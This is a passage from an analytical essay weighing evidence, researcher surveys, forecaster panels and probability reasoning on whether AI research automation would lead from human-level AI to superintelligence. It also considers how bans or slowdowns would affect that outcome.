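The trends in ECI scores and pretraining loss look roughly like straight lines that became steeper at some point, as they would if a company doubled its speed once and then stayed at the new speed. If AI progress kept speeding up AI research, the curve should eventually keep getting steeper, but less than a year of data is too little to tell which is happening.

Once AI has sped up research, progress could hold steady at the faster pace for some time even while AI does a rapidly growing share of the work. This could happen if ideas get harder to find, because researchers would then need more and more help just to keep up that pace.

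The doubling of OpenAI's task success, METR's judgement about Anthropic and the trend in choosing experiments are evidence for an accelerating loop. The two rejected papers are evidence for a slowing one. The lack of newly invented methods in TasteVal is weaker evidence for slowing, because AI that only exploits known methods faster will also exhaust them sooner. The evidence for acceleration is broader, but the evidence against it concerns the work that a self-sustaining loop would eventually need.

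Several measurements in 2027 could help to separate the two:

| Measurement | Result expected from an accelerating loop | Result expected from a slowing one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gains in capability scores, adjusted for computing power | They keep growing | They shrink after the jump |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | It keeps falling at the 2026 rate or faster | It slows once the backlog is gone |
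| Inventing training methods | New models devise methods with components that nobody has published | They still only combine or modify published methods |
| Open-ended research projects | Experts begin to accept the results | The same errors of judgement persist |

The tests will have to get harder as well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

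Even clear trends would leave their cause in doubt, because better AI, more computing power and new human ideas arrive together. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments, which could separate these causes. For example, a company could randomly assign some of its research teams the newest AI and others a model from a year earlier, and give them all the same number of chips. After several months, it could compare how much each group had reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Repeating the trial with each new generation of AI would show whether AI's contribution was growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the research.

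## How to weigh the views: surveys, forecasts and chains of conditions

No experiment has shown whether AI would keep improving far beyond the human level, so people have to judge by weighing the arguments. Surveys of AI researchers are a natural place to start. In most, researchers are asked when human-level AI will arrive, but in a few they are also asked what would happen next.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

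*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 survey of 549 people, 170 of whom replied. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that would match or beat a typical person in most professions, which is close to AGI. Respondents assumed that such AI existed and estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. The table shows the median answers.

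| Group | Replies | Response rate | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75 percent depends heavily on who replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from conferences on AGI, a field whose members might be inclined to expect early success. The most-cited authors thought superintelligence within 30 years was about as likely as not.

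AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run larger surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 edition, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. It uses the same term, high-level machine intelligence, but defines it much more demandingly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By the standard of individual people, such machines are already close to ASI, so the follow-up questions concern a further jump, from better than people to vastly better.

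| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years later | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years later | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years later | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years later | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

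The argument in the last row is that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Between 281 and 299 people answered each of these questions in 2023.

The answers hardly changed in seven years, although the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023 alone, from 2060 to 2047. Researchers apparently changed their minds about when such AI would arrive but not about what would follow. They may hold a steady view of what would follow, or they may have no firm view and pick round numbers.

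The medians also don't show how widely researchers disagreed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 edition, the middle half of the answers to the first question, about the chance of a jump within two years, ranged from 1 to 25 percent.

The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the 2024 answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Respondents answered before AI had solved major open problems in mathematics or taken over much of the programming in AI research. None of these surveys compares AI with large organisations, as the DeepMind standard does.

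### Wording and missing answers

Small changes in wording can produce very different forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two events sound nearly identical. The form of the question also mattered. People asked to name the year for a 50 percent chance put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a fixed year put it 34 years away. Answers about an intelligence explosion could be just as sensitive.

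Only 15 percent of the researchers who received the 2023 survey took part. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers unworried about AI had ignored the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that respondents were paid, and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median chance of human extinction as everyone else.

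That last check is reassuring about the answers on extinction, but it doesn't cover the questions about an intelligence explosion. Some of the missing answers may have biased the results in the opposite direction, because researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often than others and expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner.

### Laboratories and universities

Interviews give less precise numbers than surveys but explain people's reasons better. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often citing a shortage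 of computing power.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs, and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

Company researchers and academics both have incentives that could distort their views. AI companies depend on investors, so their staff have reason to exaggerate, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Universities reward criticism, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers also have first-hand experience of how quickly their systems have improved, which is a better reason for confidence than their financial interest.

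An incentive can explain why someone holds a view, but it doesn't show whether the view is true. Opinions that run against a person's incentives are more informative. For example, one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected self-improvement to be gradual rather than sudden.

A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible. This is one person's impression, but together with the early dates from researchers who had studied in Asia, it suggests that someone can expect general AI soon and still doubt that runaway growth would follow.

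The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. One researcher alone identified the themes in the transcripts. The answers are already dated. When asked what would change their minds, participants mentioned 10,000 lines of correct code, success in mathematics competitions and the discovery of new algorithms. In 2026 AI ported a 500,000-line codebase and settled several famous mathematical problems. Interviewing the same people again would show whether the doubters have changed their minds or found new reasons for doubt.

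### Panels of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050.

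The question is about what other panelists will agree on, so someone who expected people to keep raising their standards, as in the AI effect, might give a later date than the one they believed themselves.

The panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040, but did not forecast ASI itself. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be about as important as electricity, 24 percent that it would be about as important as agriculture, and 11 percent that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Someone who thought ASI was likely by 2040 would presumably have put more than 11 percent on the last of these. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates since 2025.

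Reports of expert forecasts can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated what share of panelists would say that the "rapid" scenario most closely matched AI progress by 2030, and the average expert's answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But the figure is not a probability, since experts who were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would give the same answer. The institute corrected its wording after critics noticed the error, as the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records.

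### Required steps and alternative routes

A reader who wants to go beyond other people's opinions can divide the question into parts. If ASI requires several steps after AGI, its probability is a product:

P(ASI, given AGI) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose someone lists six steps to ASI: AI learns to do all of AI research, computing power does not hold it back, new ideas keep coming, the gains spread to fields where answers are hard to check, large groups of AI systems work well together, and nobody stops the process. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the product is 26 percent, so ASI looks unlikely even though every step looks likely.

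Someone else might list four routes to ASI, any of which would be enough: larger scale, new methods, collectives and self-improvement. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the probability that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. ASI then has about a 76 percent chance, even though each route on its own will probably fail.

The same person could easily make both calculations and believe both answers, but both methods have flaws. A long list of steps can include some that are not required, since AI might not need large collectives if single systems became good enough. Splitting a step also lowers the total without any new reason for doubt. If someone divides a step rated at 80 percent in two and gives each half 80 percent, the step falls to 64 percent. A list of routes can count the same thing twice, because larger scale and bigger collectives both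 depend on cheaper computing. It can also include routes that would not be enough on their own.

Both calculations also treat their parts as independent, but the routes are correlated because they share causes. A chip shortage would hinder all of them, a ban would end all of them, and a new method that made AI much more capable would also improve collectives and self-improvement. The steps are correlated for similar reasons. AI good enough to do all of AI research would probably also be good at getting more out of scarce computing power.

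A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one where progress is easy or one where it is hard. In the easy world each step has a 98 percent chance and each route 55 percent. In the hard world the figures are 62 and 5 percent. The averages are still 80 and 30 percent, but the totals change:

| | Independent | Easy or hard world | All succeed or fail together |
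|---|---|---|---|
| Six required steps, 80% each | 26% | 47% | 80% |
| Four sufficient routes, 30% each | 76% | 57% | 30% |

With moderate correlation, the results differ by only ten points. A better calculation would combine the two methods, because some conditions apply to every route. If all four routes also need people to allow development to continue, and the chance of that is 80 percent, the probability falls from 57 percent to 46 percent.

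People estimating each probability in a chain have to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and they find this hard. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do all of AI research may carry that doubt into every later step and so count it several times. METR (2025) tried to avoid this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute by asking eight experts and ten superforecasters to imagine particular results and predict how much AI progress would then accelerate.

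### Where to start from

These calculations still need starting figures, which people take from different sources. One source is the history of technology, but the figure depends on which technologies one chooses. Chess programs passed the world champion in 1997 and kept improving, but airliners fly no faster than they did around 1960. Engineers knew how to build faster ones, but most passengers would not pay for the extra speed.

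The chess comparison suggests that the human level is no special barrier, while the airliner comparison suggests that progress can stop when further improvement is not worth the cost. Neither involves a machine that could do almost everything. AI that was better at research would be worth a great deal to the companies building it, so progress in AI is less likely to stop for lack of demand than progress in airliners was.

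The record of predictions about AI is another possible starting point, and it includes failures in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists in which 17 percent expected adult human-level intelligence in 20 years. More recently, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

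Müller and Bostrom warn that forecasts tend to put human-level AI about 25 years away, whenever they are made. Their own survey and two later ones fit this pattern. Their respondents gave a median date about 27 years ahead, and both the researchers surveyed in 2023 and the expert panel of 2026 gave one 24 years ahead. The definitions became more demanding over time, which may partly explain why the gap stayed so similar.

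On specific tests, forecasters have more often expected too little:

- AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).
- The median expert expected AI to reach 33 percent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of its problems soon after the survey closed.
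- In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. AI disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture less than three years later.

People have therefore tended to be too optimistic about general ability and too pessimistic about particular tasks. Predictions of ASI are about general ability, so the first error is more relevant to them. But if AI keeps mastering particular tasks earlier than expected, fewer tasks will remain on which it could fall short.

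Accuracy about the near future does not show who is right about the distant future, because people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what they will lead to. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

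Some forecasters start from trends. The AI Futures Project's model originally used METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes later improvements to the model. Anyone can check a trend, but small errors in its rate compound quickly. If effective compute grew between fivefold and twentyfold a year, the highest estimate would be four times the lowest after one year and about a million times the lowest after ten. Genewein and colleagues warn that under such uncertainty a median forecast may be of little use for making decisions.

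They also note that growth in natural systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Early on, this curve looks just like one that never levels off. The trend therefore gives good reason to expect several more years of progress, but much weaker reason to expect any particular end point.

### Who has to prove the case?

Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. That is reasonable for a claim as specific as a thousandfold increase in intelligence within months, but less so as a general rule, because predicting that ASI would not follow from general AI also requires reasons.

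The more a claim rules out, the more evidence it needs. "ASI within two years of AGI" rules out every slower path. "ASI never" rules out success by anyone, using any method, at any time. "ASI within several decades, if development continues" rules out less than either, so it can start from a more moderate probability.

Evidence can bring people with different initial estimates closer together. Suppose one reader gives ASI a 20 percent chance and another gives it 60 percent. Both then see a result that is three times as likely if ASI would follow as if it would not. The first reader's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43 percent, and the second's from 3:2 to 9:2, or 82 percent. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise their estimates to 69 and 93 percent.

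Some people object to putting numbers on such uncertain events. AI Impacts replies that governments have to guess, because any decision to speed up or restrain a technology already relies on assumptions about its effects. Readers who refuse to name a probability will likewise still act as if one of the views were true.

### If people stop it

Chalmers's argument applies only "absent defeaters", which include a ban. To turn his conclusion into a forecast, one has to multiply its probability by the chance that no defeater occurs. For example, if there is a 70 percent chance of ASI given continued development, and an 80 percent chance that development continues, the forecast is 56 percent.

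Support for a ban or a slowdown is no longer unusual. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies argued in a signed letter that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

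Most of these proposals would delay ASI, not prevent it permanently. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI 2027 team wants to postpone superintelligence to 2040 and does not think people can prevent it altogether. If the team succeeded, "ASI by 2035" would be false, but "ASI eventually" might still be true.

A permanent ban would have to survive every change of government and every crisis. If it had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years and a 13 percent chance of lasting 100. Continued research on algorithms would also make it harder to enforce. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 of the same chips in five years. A ban that also slowed this research would last longer.

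A delay by one company would have much less effect. Its competitors could carry on, and if one of them was nearly as advanced, the first ASI would arrive only slightly later. The company could also keep running small experiments during the pause and use the results once it resumed training.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could already require its companies to slow down, with little preparation. Whether it would do so depends partly on how fast AI is improving, which also affects other steps in the chain. Rapid progress might frighten governments into acting, or it might leave them too little time. Slow progress would give them more time but perhaps less reason to act. A forecaster who multiplies in the same chance of a ban however fast AI is improving is again treating connected events as independent.

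### What should change a fair reader's mind

An observation helps decide between the two sides only if they expected different things. Another record score in a mathematics contest would surprise almost nobody, so it should change few minds. The results in the last column of the table would be more useful, and most of them could favour either side, depending on how they turn out.

| Disagreement | What those who expect ASI predict | What doubters predict | What should move a fair reader |
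|---|---|---|---|
| Can self-improvement sustain itself? | Each generation of AI speeds up research more than the last | A burst of progress, then a slowdown as ideas or experiments run short | Whether gains grow or shrink over several generations when computing power is fixed |
| Can groups of AI systems do what their members cannot? | Larger groups keep solving harder problems | Extra agents soon add little | Whether thousands of agents make discoveries that a few dozen cannot make with the same computing power |
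| Can AI trained on human work form basic new concepts? | Scientists adopt concepts from AI in several fields | AI solves hard problems only by combining or extending known ideas | One such concept in wide use, or many more years of solved problems without any |
| Will AI's weaknesses disappear? | Continual learning, long projects and strategy catch up | At least one important weakness remains | How the gap changes on new tasks that developers did not train for |
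| Can better thinking speed up slow fields? | AI finds ways to need fewer trials and experiments | Waiting for the physical world keeps the pace close to today's | The time from a new idea to an approved drug |
| Will people still add something to AI's work? | Experts stop improving on it in one occupation after another | People using AI stay ahead of AI alone in most occupations | Blind comparisons of AI alone with AI and a skilled person |
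| Will people stop development? | Any pause is short or covers only some developers | Governments agree on limits and enforce them for decades | Whether limits survive the first time that keeping them is very expensive |
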